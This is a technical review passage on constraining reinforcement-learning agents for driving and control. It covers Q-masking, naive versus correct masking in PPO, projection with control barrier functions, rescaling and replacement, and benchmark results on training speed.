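Taking the maximum value over all actions can be correct if the rule check comes after the agent's choice. *Lane Change Decision-making through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Rule-based Constraints* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a deep Q-network trained on a simulated three-lane motorway with up to 12 other cars. The agent chooses to stay in its lane, change left or change right. A controller then predicts the paths of the cars involved and cancels the lane change if they would come too close. The agent can therefore propose "change left" in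 any state. If the algorithm records the outcome under the proposed action, the network learns the value of that proposal from experience.

### Q-masking in lane changes and at junctions

Mukadam and colleagues first used masks in deep Q-networks for driving in 2017, when they introduced Q-masking for lane changes. *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes Q-masking as a mask on the network's output values. The network makes the high-level decision to change lanes, and the mask adds prior knowledge, constraints and information from the low-level controller that steers the car.

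Niu and colleagues compare their emergency vehicle's rule mask to this technique. If the highest-valued action breaks a traffic rule, their program rejects it and takes the next best, which amounts to choosing the highest-valued permitted action. They expect the agent to spend fewer episodes learning road layout and traffic rules. When the simulator blocks a command for safety reasons, they leave that step out of the network's training.

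*Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (Tram, Batkovic and colleagues, 2019) uses Q-masking to remove meaningless actions rather than unsafe ones. The agent approaches one or two crossing points and has six actions: go first, give way, or follow one of up to four other cars. If only two other cars are present, the mask removes the two "follow" actions that have no car to follow. To avoid collisions, the method relies on the reward and on a planner that turns each decision into a speed profile. In an earlier version, the agent received a large penalty for choosing a car that did not exist. It quickly learned not to, so the mask may have saved little training.

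Tram and colleagues' network multiplies the action values by the mask. If the mask consists of ones and zeros, a forbidden action gets a value of 0, which is the highest value whenever all the permitted actions have negative values. With permitted values of −2 and −5, for example, the agent would pick the forbidden action. Replacing the forbidden action's value with a large negative number avoids this.

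### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

In 2025, Delavari and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had benchmarked state-dependent masks and similar reductions of the action list together in a realistic driving simulator. Huang and Ontañón had compared masks with penalties in detail, but in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. Before their study, developers had used masks in agents for *StarCraft II* and for *Dota 2*, which has 1,837,080 actions in its full list, but had described the masks in only a few sentences.

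The agent controls a base and a worker and must gather resources. It receives a reward of 1 when the worker harvests a resource and another 1 when the worker brings it back to the base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents for 500,000 steps on maps of 4×4, 10×10, 16×16 and 24×24 squares, and averaged the results over four random seeds.

Each action has eight parts, including the square of the unit that should act. Usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can command, so a random choice of square is valid 12.5% of the time on the smallest map and about 0.35% on the largest. The mask covers this choice and the choice of attack target, but the agent can still make other mistakes, such as choosing an impossible direction.

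Huang and Ontañón compared this mask with penalties of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for each invalid action. They also tried what they call naive masking, in which the agent draws its actions from the masked probabilities but the algorithm computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. In the four-manoeuvre example, a naive agent would choose each of the three allowed manoeuvres with probability one third, but learn with the gradient 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25. Finally, they trained agents with the correct mask and tested them without it.

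The table shows the average return over the last ten episodes. For the agents that kept the same treatment throughout, the percentage is the share of training they needed to reach a return of 40.

| Treatment | 4 × 4 | 10 × 10 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 40.00 (8.67%) | 40.00 (11.13%) | 40.00 (11.47%) | 40.00 (18.38%) |
| Penalty of 0.01 | 40.00 (14.32%) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
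| Naive masking | 59.61 (11.74%) | 40.00 (13.97%) | 40.00 (30.59%) | 38.50 (49.14%) |
| Mask removed after training | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

Of the four penalties, 0.01 gave the best or joint best result on every map, yet no penalised agent averaged a return above 1 on the three larger maps. There, nearly all the agents with a penalty above zero had stopped selecting invalid squares by the end of training but had not learned to harvest. The masked agents found their first reward after about 250 to 400 steps, while the penalised agents took between 2,000 and 17,000. Heavier penalties gave worse results because they discouraged the agents from exploring, and a penalty of 1 led to a return of zero even on the smallest map.

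These differences probably overstate how much a mask would help a driving agent with five manoeuvres. On the largest game map, more than 99% of random selections are invalid, whereas a car in light traffic can often perform most of its manoeuvres. The smallest map is a closer comparison, although 87.5% of random selections are still invalid. On that map, the agent trained with a well-chosen penalty also reached the target, but the masked agent did so in about three fifths as many steps.

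Without their masks, the agents still harvested, but less well on larger maps. On the two largest maps, they selected an invalid square at least 150 times per episode on average. This is consistent with the zero gradient, because training had not directly lowered the scores of those squares. An invalid selection in the game only wastes a step, but a forbidden lane change can cause a crash. The motorway agents of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff also did worse when they drove without the check they had trained with.

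### Whether masking changes the PPO gradient

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff state that masking changes neither the PPO objective nor its gradient, but in Huang and Ontañón's example the gradient changes. Both papers mask a discrete list of actions and use the same algorithm, so they appear to contradict each other.

The explanation lies in which probabilities the update uses. To choose an action, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff add random noise to the logarithm of each permitted action's probability and take the largest result. With their type of noise, this is equivalent to drawing from the masked probabilities, which are one third each in the example. For the update, they argue that the chosen action is always safe and that the mask does not change the probabilities of safe actions. The mask would then not change PPO's ratio of new to old probability, ρ.

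However, the mask does modify the probabilities of safe actions, because it rescales them to add up to 1. If Z is the total probability that the network gives to the permitted actions, the ratio for the policy that drives the car is

ρ(masked) = ρ × Z(old) / Z(new)

The two ratios agree only if Z stays the same. Suppose an update lowers the network's probability for the forbidden "change left" from 0.25 to 0.10 and raises each of the other three from 0.25 to 0.30. The car still chooses each permitted action one third of the time, so the masked ratio is 1. The unmasked ratio for each permitted action is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, which is already the upper clipping limit in PPO with ε = 0.2.

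As written, the update of Krasowski, Wang and Althoff is naive masking, in which the agent acts on masked probabilities but learns from unmasked ones. The gradient formula is unchanged because it still contains the original probabilities, but it is no longer the exact gradient of the masked policy the agent follows. A later survey by Krasowski, Wang, Althoff and colleagues defines the masked policy with the rescaled probabilities and credits the formula to Huang and Ontañón.

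The practical difference can still be small. If the advantages are exact, they average to zero over the masked policy's choices in each state, so the extra terms in the naive gradient cancel out. For example, if the advantages of "hold speed", "slow down" and "change right" are 2, −1 and −1, the naive gradients for the score of "change left" when the agent chooses each action are −0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which average to zero. The averages for the other three scores also match those of the correct gradient.

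In practice the advantages are noisy estimates, and the cancellation holds only for the first update on a batch, because PPO reuses each batch several times (ten in the game experiment) and the probabilities change between updates. The noise matters most when few actions are allowed. If only "slow down" passes the check, the correct gradient is zero, but the naive gradient still changes the scores by an amount that depends on the error in the estimated advantage.

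This may explain why naive masking became slower on the larger game maps, where the agent could command only two of several hundred squares. On the 10 × 10 map, it needed 13.97% of training to reach the target, against 11.13% with correct masking. On the 24 × 24 map, it needed about 246,000 steps instead of 92,000, and its final return was slightly lower. Huang and Ontañón also found that the naive policy changed far more between updates than the others did, and they warn that it might do badly on harder tasks. On the smallest map, however, the naive agent earned the highest return because it learned to cross the map and harvest additional resources.

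The motorway agent has only three ordinary manoeuvres and a fallback, so it is closer to the small-map case, except in dense traffic, when few manoeuvres pass the check. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff did not train a version with the rescaled probabilities, so it is unknown how much the naive update hurt their agent's performance. The update could not have made the car less safe while the check was running, because the mask still restricted which manoeuvres the car could perform.

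## Limiting and correcting steering and acceleration

For steering and acceleration, a rule check has to work with ranges of commands rather than a list of manoeuvres. Fixed ranges are routine. For example, *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) describes a driving agent, trained on recorded traffic, that squashes each network output into a fixed interval and then scales it to the acceleration and steering the car can physically deliver. A safety rule, however, needs a range that changes with the situation.

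Suppose a car's acceleration can range from −8 m/s² (full braking) to 3 m/s². The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 34 metres behind another travelling at 17.5 m/s, and the rule check allows an acceleration of at most −1 m/s². The permitted range is then −8 to −1 m/s².

### Rescaling, projection and replacement

Rescaling treats the agent's output as a position within whatever range is permitted at the moment. If the full range runs from a(min) to a(max) and the permitted range from l to u, an output a becomes

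l + (a − a(min)) × (u − l) / (a(max) − a(min))

In the example this is −8 + (a + 8) × 7/11. An output of 3 becomes −1, 0 becomes about −2.9, and −8 stays the same. Rescaling is a form of action masking, because no output can lead to a forbidden command. However, it also changes outputs that were already permitted, such as −2, which becomes −4.2.

Krasowski and colleagues use this formula in their survey but require the permitted range to have the same centre as the full range. The full range here is centred on −2.5, so the widest range they could use is −4 to −1, and the car could not brake harder than −4. De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen, in *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also apply the formula to off-centre ranges and offer a version with a fixed point, which is useful for steering. If the car may steer between −2 and 5 degrees, plain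 rescaling turns the middle output into 1.5 degrees, whereas the fixed-point version can keep the car steering straight ahead. The fixed point has to be permitted in every situation, so it cannot be zero acceleration in the braking example.

Projection executes the permitted command nearest to the proposal:

the â that minimises |â − a|, subject to l ≤ â ≤ u

With an upper limit of −1, this is the smaller of a and −1. Permitted proposals pass through unchanged.

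Replacement also leaves permitted proposals alone, but it swaps a forbidden one for a command that need not be anywhere near it:

a if a is permitted, otherwise ψ(s)

The function ψ(s) can pick a random value from the permitted range or call a fallback controller. In the table, the fallback is assumed to brake at 3 m/s².

| Agent's output | Rescaling | Projection | Random replacement | Fallback |
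|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | −1 | Anything from −8 to −1 | −3 |
| 0 | −2.9 | −1 | Anything from −8 to −1 | −3 |
| −2 | −4.2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

### Control barrier functions

The limit of −1 can come from a control barrier function, a common way to set the constraints for projection. This is a function h of the state that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The check permits a command only if h does not fall too fast:

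dh/dt ≥ −k h

The closer the car gets to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. For following another car, h could be the gap minus 2 metres minus 1.5 seconds of travel, or s − 2 − 1.5v. It changes at the rate v(lead) − v − 1.5a, so the condition becomes

a ≤ (v(lead) − v + k h) / 1.5

In the example, h is 34 − 2 − 30 = 2 metres. With k = 0.5 per second, the limit is (−2.5 + 1)/1.5 = −1 m/s².

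Because the acceleration enters this condition linearly, finding the nearest permitted command is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. Finding a suitable h is hard, especially with moving obstacles. The limit is also useless if it requires harder braking than the car can produce.

Model predictive control is the other common basis for projection. The program searches for a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the agent's proposal and ends in a state from which a known controller can keep the car safe. If it finds none, it continues with the sequence from the previous step. Krasowski and colleagues report that small numerical errors often left their projection problems without a solution, so projection needs such a backup in practice.

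### What the agent gets to try

A policy for continuous commands usually outputs a normal distribution and samples each command from it. Suppose the distribution for acceleration has a mean of 0, which would hold the car's speed, and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². About 84% of the sampled accelerations are then above the limit of −1 m/s².

Rescaling shifts the whole distribution of commands to a mean of −2.9 and narrows it to a standard deviation of 0.64. The agent still tries commands on both sides of the mean, and the best of them can move the mean in either direction.

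Under projection, the car brakes at exactly 1 m/s² in 84% of cases and explores harder braking in the other 16%. It hardly ever learns whether braking at 3 m/s² would have been better. Repeated projection also keeps the car at the edge of what is safe. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few unsafe proposals in a row could quickly shrink the set of permitted actions to almost nothing.

Random replacement spreads the 84% evenly over the range from −8 to −1 m/s². The car explores widely, but it does not do what the agent has learned. It brakes at about 4 m/s² on average, and at more than 5 m/s² in over a third of cases, although the agent was trying to hold its speed. With a fallback controller, the car explores little because it executes the same command in 84% of cases.

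### Many proposals, one effect

After projection, proposals of −0.5 and 2 both make the car brake at 1 m/s² and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell that −0.5 was closer to the allowed range. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). It matters most when the policy's mean is far inside the forbidden range. With a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, only about one proposal in 740 falls below −1, so almost every step in that situation gives the agent no information about how to accelerate.

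The effect depends partly on where the program applies the projection. If the projection is part of the environment, the agent proposes 2 and observes the result. The learning algorithm needs no changes, but the network that estimates action values has to learn from experience that all proposals above −1 have the same value. If the projection is the last layer of the policy, the algorithm computes the gradient through it. The output stays at −1 for any proposal above the limit, so the gradient there is zero. If the agent also controls the steering, only the part of the gradient at right angles to the boundary becomes zero, so the agent can still learn to steer while the filter corrects its acceleration.

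Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both arrangements. In their experiments, aliasing was more harmful when the projection was part of the policy.

The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction. At 0.1 per m/s² of correction, a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² incurs a penalty of 0.3, and one of −0.5 m/s² a penalty of 0.05. The penalty shrinks as proposals approach the permitted range, so the agent can learn which way to adjust. Markgraf and Althoff found in 2023 that agents with proportional penalties often did better than agents with a constant penalty or none, and Bejarano and colleagues confirmed this on real quadrotors in 2025. With a suitable penalty, projection inside the policy matched or outperformed projection in the environment on a range of tasks.

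### Which action the agent learns from

After a correction, the program can reward or penalize the original proposal, as with a shield, or it can learn from the command that the car executed. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. Suppose projection changes a proposal of 0 to −1, the step earns a reward of 0.5, and the penalty for the correction is 0.1. The program can record the proposal of 0 with the full reward of 0.5, record it with the reduced reward of 0.4, record the executed command of −1 with a reward of 0.5, or record both of the last two.

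| What the agent learns from | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0 | 0.5 |
| Proposal plus penalty | 0 | 0.4 |
| Executed action | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 and −1, as separate records | 0.4 and 0.5 |

Which action to store depends on the algorithm. PPO is on-policy, so it requires each batch to contain actions produced by its current policy, which is true of the proposed action but not the executed one. Off-policy algorithms, such as deep Q-networks, can learn from actions from any source, so they can use the executed action.

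The error in PPO grows with the size of the correction. Suppose the policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and random replacement executes an action of −6. If the mean then shifts by 0.1 towards braking, PPO's probability ratio for that action rises to 1.8, well above the usual clipping limit of 1.2. For an action of −1, which projection would have produced, the ratio rises only to 1.1. Storing executed actions should therefore do more harm with replacement than with projection.

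Storing only the executed actions has a drawback for off-policy algorithms too. The agent gets no evidence against the forbidden actions it proposes, so it may keep proposing them. Storing both the proposed and the executed actions addresses this.

When the agent's output is rescaled to fit the permitted range, the program should store the original output. The command sent to the car differs from that output whenever the permitted range is narrower than the full range, so training on executed commands would be inconsistent. De Cooman and colleagues store the output before rescaling, which makes rescaling part of the agent's environment.

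### A benchmark on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, projection and replacement on two control tasks that don't involve driving. In one, the agent must balance an inverted pendulum. In the other, it must hold a simulated quadrotor, which moves only in a vertical plane, in place despite random disturbances. The goal in both tasks is to stay close to one fixed state.

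The experiments used PPO with continuous and with discrete actions, deep Q-networks, and TD3 and SAC, two off-policy algorithms for continuous actions. Each agent trained for 60,000 steps on the pendulum or 200,000 on the quadrotor, with ten random seeds per configuration. All the restricted agents used the same set of safe states, and none ever left it.

Nearly all the trained agents balanced the pendulum equally well, but the methods differed more clearly on the quadrotor. The table shows average reward in test runs, with the rule check still on for the restricted agents. Values closer to zero are better.

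| Method | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Projection | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Projection with penalty | −0.33 | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Random replacement | −0.39 | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| Random replacement with penalty | −0.28 | −0.11 | −0.21 |

Every form of restriction was far better than none for continuous PPO and TD3. Without restrictions, continuous PPO had a violation rate of 0.94 in the tests and TD3 had a rate of 0.95. With discrete actions, however, unrestricted PPO had no violations in the tests and did at least as well as every restricted version.

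Replacement performed best during training when averaged over all five algorithms, but no method was consistently best in the table. Many of the gaps between the restricted PPO agents are also uncertain, because most of these agents had standard deviations of around 0.1. As a source of replacement actions, a fallback controller did better than random draws with continuous PPO (−0.27 against −0.39) but worse with TD3 (−0.26 against −0.19).

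The choice of which action the agent learned from had a clearer effect. When continuous PPO learned from executed actions under random replacement, its reward fell to −0.43, and the trained agent still needed correcting in 86% of steps. TD3 trained the same way scored −0.18 and needed correcting in 7% of steps. With projection, learning from executed actions raised TD3's reward slightly, from −0.25 to −0.21, but lowered continuous PPO's from −0.31 to −0.44.

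The penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections on average during training. Its largest effect in the tests was on discrete PPO with projection, where the share of corrected steps fell from 46% to 2%. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible, and learning from the executed actions only with off-policy algorithms. They advise against projection unless the engineer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller, because projection was harder to implement than replacement and needed more corrections.

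### Permitted sets that are not intervals

Masking was at a disadvantage in that benchmark because the permitted actions had to form a centred box, with a separate range for each command. A box suits a car poorly because tyres share their grip between braking and cornering, so the commands they can deliver form roughly a disc. If the total grip is 8 m/s², the largest square inside the disc covers 64% of it and limits braking to 5.7 m/s², even on a straight road.

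Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extend masking to convex sets, meaning sets that contain the whole straight line between any two of their points. They propose three masks:

- The ray mask draws a line from the centre of the permitted set through the agent's output and shrinks the distance along that line until the full range fits inside the set. In the braking example, with a centre of −4.5, an output of 0 becomes −2.4, while an output of −6 stays the same.
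- The generator mask describes the set as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors. The agent chooses the weights, each between −1 and 1. In the example, the command is −4.5 + 3.5β, and the agent chooses β.
- The distributional mask cuts off the part of the probability distribution outside the set and scales up the rest, as masking does for discrete actions.

They tested these masks with PPO on four tasks: a point that must reach a goal behind an obstacle, two quadrotors, and a simulated walking robot with a limit on total power. In the obstacle task, permitted actions covered about 70% of the full range on average. The three masks averaged returns between −20 and 19, compared with −60 for random replacement and −71 for an unrestricted agent that lost 100 points for a collision. The replacement agents often reached the goal in training but frequently failed in tests, when the policy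 no longer drew its actions at random. On the quadrotors, where permitted actions covered only 25% to 28% of the range, replacement did about as well as masking.

On the walking robot, agents with the ray mask scored 1,942 on average, and those with replacement scored 235. Standard PPO scored 1 because every breach of the power limit ended the episode. Without the limit, it scored 2,178, so the masked agents lost little by staying within the limit. Only 0.05% of the unrestricted agent's actions would have respected it.

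The distributional mask was too slow for the walking robot because it took about 170 times the computing time of standard PPO, compared with 1.6 times for the generator mask and 2.7 times for the ray mask. Its update was also flawed because it left out the effect of the cut-off on the probabilities, which is the continuous version of naive masking.

The error can reverse the direction of an update. With a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and an upper limit of −1, the permitted draws average about −1.5. A draw of −1.2 is gentler braking than that average, so if it turns out well, the policy should shift towards gentler braking. The simplified gradient uses the original mean of 0 instead, so it shifts the policy towards harder braking. As with discrete masks, such errors average out only if the advantages are exact.

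Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025) correct the learning update in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. For a single interval, they calculate the probability inside it exactly, as the difference between two values of the cumulative distribution. For other convex sets, they estimate this probability from a box inside the set and a box around it. The more accurate updates significantly improved results on three benchmark tasks.

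They also speed up the sampling. The simplest method is to draw from the original distribution until it produces a permitted value. In the braking example, this takes about six draws when the distribution's mean is 0 but about 740 when it is 2. Their program therefore switches after a set number of failed attempts to a slower random walk inside the permitted set, which has a predictable running time.

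*Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) replaces the hand-derived formula with a learned mapping into the set of permitted actions. *CAMEL* (2025) takes approximate ranges from a language model and rescales the agent's output into them, but switches this mask off at random so that the agent can find better actions outside them. Switching the mask off is suitable for advice about good actions, but not for a safety rule, which has to hold at every step.

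### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

Suppose a car can steer up to 10 degrees to either side and must steer at least 4 degrees to miss an obstacle. The permitted angles are −10 to −4 and 4 to 10 degrees. A single interval that covers both ranges also includes zero, which leads straight into the obstacle, so an engineer who uses one interval has to choose a side for the agent in advance. De Cooman and colleagues give this case as the main limitation of their method.

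A convex set of permitted actions also cannot include both a left turn and a right turn without including the forbidden actions between them. The obstacle task of Stolz and colleagues avoids this problem by permitting only moves that stay on the near side of a straight line touching the obstacle. The point can then slide along the line in either direction, but a car at speed cannot move sideways like that.

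Projection can handle two separate groups of permitted angles, but a small change in the proposed angle can then cause a large change in the corrected one. If the permitted angles closest to zero are −4 and 4 degrees, a proposal of −0.1 becomes −4 and a proposal of 0.1 becomes 4, while 0 is equally close to both. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the permitted set is convex partly to rule out such ties.

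Cutting off the distribution works better here. Stolz and colleagues show that a distribution restricted to several separate intervals is a weighted mixture of the distributions on each one. The weight of an interval is its share of the total permitted probability:

wᵢ = Zᵢ / (Z₁ + Z₂ + …)

where Zᵢ is the probability that the original policy gives to interval i. With a mean of −1 degree and a standard deviation of 4, the left interval has a probability of 0.214 and the right one 0.103. The agent therefore steers left 68% of the time and right 32%, and training can change these shares by moving the mean. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) likewise places no condition on the shape of the permitted set.

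An agent that samples a new steering angle ten times a second could still switch sides halfway through the manoeuvre. Having it first choose "pass left" or "pass right", and then a steering angle within the interval for that side, would prevent this.

### Comparisons on driving tasks

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues covers several driving studies of these methods. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that agents with a continuous mask learned slightly faster than agents with projection. Wang (2022) found that an agent with projected continuous commands reached the goal more often than an agent with masked discrete actions, but the masked agent had only three actions to choose from, which may explain the difference. Cheng and colleagues (2019) used projection with a barrier function for car-following, and their agent learned faster than an unrestricted one. None of these studies compares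 all three methods.

Later driving studies leave the same gap. De Cooman and colleagues compare rescaling with no restriction on a simulated motorway, but not with projection or replacement. Delavari and colleagues compare two restrictions on their grid of steering and throttle settings. One masks combinations that the car cannot physically follow in its present state, and the other allows only small changes to the current steering angle.

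## Effect on training speed and computing time

A crash during training ends the episode as well as bringing a penalty, so an agent that often crashes gets little experience of what happens further down the road. Suppose one action in five causes a crash and the agent chooses at random. Its probability of surviving 20 decisions is 0.8²⁰, or roughly one episode in 87. The average episode lasts about five decisions, so the agent needs about 430 decisions on average to get that far for the first time. If a rule check blocks the action that causes the crash, the agent gets there in 20 decisions every time. When overtaking a lorry takes 20 decisions and the reward comes at the end, an unrestricted agent has hardly any successes to learn from.

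A rule check also means the agent doesn't have to learn the crash penalty. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of −20, Q-learning needs seven crashes to lower an action's value from 0 to about −10. An agent that stores its values in a table has to repeat this in every state where the action is dangerous. Blocking actions also reduces the number of trials needed, because the agent has fewer actions to compare and has to try each one several times when results vary.

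Restricting actions saves more training time when exploration is more dangerous. If only one action in 50 is fatal, an agent exploring at random survives 20 decisions in two episodes out of three, so the restriction saves much less. Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey that unrestricted agents may sometimes learn more about how a system moves because they explore unsafe actions. In their own pendulum and quadrotor experiments, however, the restricted agents earned more reward at the start and then converged about as fast as the unrestricted ones, or faster.

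### What theory predicts

Theorists measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with following the best policy from the start. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives an algorithm whose regret after T steps grows no faster than

√(HSAT)

apart from logarithmic factors, once T is large enough. H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. Earlier work had proved that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

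The average loss per step is the regret divided by T, or √(HSA/T), so the agent needs about HSA/ε² steps to reduce it to ε. This number of steps is proportional to the number of actions, A, while the regret grows with the square root of A. Removing two of five actions in every state would lower this bound on regret by 23% and the number of steps needed by 40%. A rule check that keeps the agent out of dangerous states also reduces the number of states, S.

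The square root also appears when the agent discounts later rewards. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) gives upper and lower bounds that both grow with √(SAT)/(1 − γ)^1.5.

These results apply to agents that keep a separate entry for every state and action, which is impractical for a driving agent. The algorithms also encourage exploration by adding a bonus to the estimated value of rarely tried actions, which ordinary deep Q-networks do not do. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) proves a similar bound for a form of Q-learning, but shows that without such bonuses the algorithm can keep losing reward at a constant rate even on simple problems.

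The bounds also don't account for a neural network's use of the same weights in every situation. Huang and Ontañón found that game agents learn faster when invalid actions are masked than when they are penalised. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this difference to the shared weights.

Zabounidis and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to walk along a corridor and go down a staircase at the end. Without a mask, every update in the corridor makes "descend" less likely, because the action achieves nothing there. The network uses the same weights at the staircase, so the action also becomes less likely there before the agent has ever reached it. For a simplified policy with fixed features, they prove that the probability of descending at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n,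 where n is the number of actions and K is the cumulative effect of the updates so far. A mask excludes "descend" from the corridor updates. Similarly, early crashes in dense traffic could make a driving agent less likely to change lanes on an empty road.

Action masking had a large effect on training in *Craftax*, a game with 43 actions. Without a mask, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames, and it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a Transformer-based network, masked agents needed 63% of the training frames to reach a return of 1.0 and unmasked agents needed 84%, though the standard deviations over four seeds were 11 to 12 percentage points. With a recurrent network, the figures were 16% and 29%. The mask mainly sped up training for the Transformer-based agents, since their final scores were similar, at 45.6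 with the mask and 43.9 without.

### Speed and position limits on a motorway

The clearest time saving in a driving task comes from De Cooman and colleagues, who trained agents on a simulated three-lane motorway. The motorway is a closed circuit with straight and curved sections and a 30 m/s speed limit. The agent chooses a desired speed and sideways position, and separate controllers carry out both. The other cars follow fixed rules modelled on human driving.

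The limits come from the safe-distance formula with a reaction time of zero, rearranged to give a speed. For a car ahead travelling at speed vl, the highest speed the agent may request is

√(vl² + 2b(s − s(min)))

where b is the maximum deceleration, s the gap and s(min) the smallest acceptable gap. If the car ahead is doing 25 m/s, b is 8 m/s² and there are 5 metres to spare, the agent may request up to 26.6 m/s. The program calculates this for every visible car ahead that overlaps the agent's path and takes the lowest result. It applies the same formula to cars in front and behind to find a safe range of sideways positions, and rescales the agent's output into these limits.

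The reward penalises following too closely, straying from the desired speed or the lane centre, and failing to keep right when there is room, with an extra penalty for a collision. The unrestricted agent has to learn safe driving from these penalties alone. De Cooman and colleagues trained each version with ten random seeds, using the off-policy algorithm TD3, and ran five test episodes at regular intervals. An episode lasted 5,000 steps unless the car crashed.

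The restricted agents converged after roughly 200,000 training steps, and the unrestricted agents after roughly 800,000. The restricted agents never crashed in the test episodes, even at the start of training. The unrestricted agents crashed often early on and never stopped crashing entirely. The fourfold reduction in training steps understates the difference, because the unrestricted agents never drove as well as the restricted ones, even after longer training.

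The ten seeds make the result more convincing than most, but it comes from one motorway in a proprietary simulator, where other drivers behave predictably. De Cooman and colleagues also tried limits on two standard control tasks, with smaller gains. In the first, an agent had to swing up a pendulum and balance it. Limits that helped it balance gave higher rewards early in training but did not make it converge sooner, because the agent needed extra time to learn how the limits changed the effect of its outputs. The unrestricted agent already learned quickly, and every version solved the task in under 50,000 steps.

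In the second task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the unrestricted agent crashed or ended up far from the landing zone in most early episodes. Limits that kept the craft upright and slowed its descent prevented many of these failures, and with two of the three rescaling formulas the agent also converged faster. This fits the survival calculation, since the limits helped most in the task where the unrestricted agent failed in most of its early episodes. The third formula gave the same early advantage but no faster convergence, so convergence speed also depends on how the program maps outputs into the permitted range.

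### Steering limits in CARLA

Delavari and colleagues restricted steering, rather than dangerous manoeuvres, for a PPO agent driving in Town07, one of CARLA's simulated towns. The throttle is either 0 or 0.2. On a steering scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), the full set has 11 values, from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. A fixed reduction keeps only the five values from −0.2 to 0.2.

The other two designs depend on the current steering value. The dynamic mask keeps all 11 values on the list but permits only those within 0.2 of the current one. Relative steering replaces the list with five changes, from −0.2 to 0.2, and the program adds the selected change to the current value. Delavari and colleagues trained each agent for 4 million steps. The target in the table is 60% of the best average episode reward. The last column gives the share of five test runs in which the trained agent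 completed the full training route.

| Steering choices | Steps to target | Full route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative, within ±0.5 | 1.02 million | 80% |
| Fixed set of five values | 1.41 million | 100% |
| Relative, within ±1 | 1.66 million | 40% |
| Full set of 11 values | 1.88 million | 100% |
| Dynamic mask on the full set | 2.75 million | 100% |

Training with relative steering within ±0.5 was almost twice as fast as with the full action set, but the dynamic mask needed 46% more steps than no mask. The paper's abstract credits both the dynamic and relative schemes with "a favorable balance between learning speed, control precision, and generalization", but the claim about learning speed holds only for relative steering.

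The dynamic mask took 2.7 times as many training steps as relative steering within ±0.5, although both permit almost the same movements of the wheel. The number of permitted actions cannot explain that difference. A likelier explanation is that the dynamic mask requires the network to learn separate scores for 11 steering values, of which it can try at most five at any moment. With relative steering, "a little further left" is the same output on every bend. Two smaller fixed sets, each with only three steering values, earned less reward, probably because the car could not manoeuvre well enough.

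The order in the table may also be partly due to chance. Delavari and colleagues do not report how many random seeds they used or any variation between repeated training runs. If each figure comes from a single run, a second run could change the order.

The reward target is also a loose measure of driving ability. A car near the lane centre earns a positive reward at almost every step, including 10 points for any speed between 1 and 25 km/h, so a slower car collects more reward because it takes more steps to finish the route. The agent limited to relative steering within ±1 reached the target before the agent with the full action set, but after training it completed the training route in only two of five runs and never completed a test route with several turns.

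None of these designs contains a traffic rule. They stop the car from jerking the wheel, but it can still steer gradually off the road or into another vehicle. The agent has fewer options to compare, but it still has to learn from crashes which are dangerous. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how much a check that blocks collisions would shorten training.

### Traffic rules and junctions

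In *Fuzzy Action-Masked Reinforcement Learning Behavior Planning for Highly Automated Driving*, Rudolf, Gao and colleagues (2022) based their action mask on traffic rules. The mask restricts lane changes but not speed, and prohibits overtaking on the right and cutting in front of faster traffic. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the car behind is close" can be partly true, so the engineer does not have to set an exact distance at which a car counts as close. Delavari and colleagues report that the mask made training converge faster in simulated motorway merging, but they give no figures.

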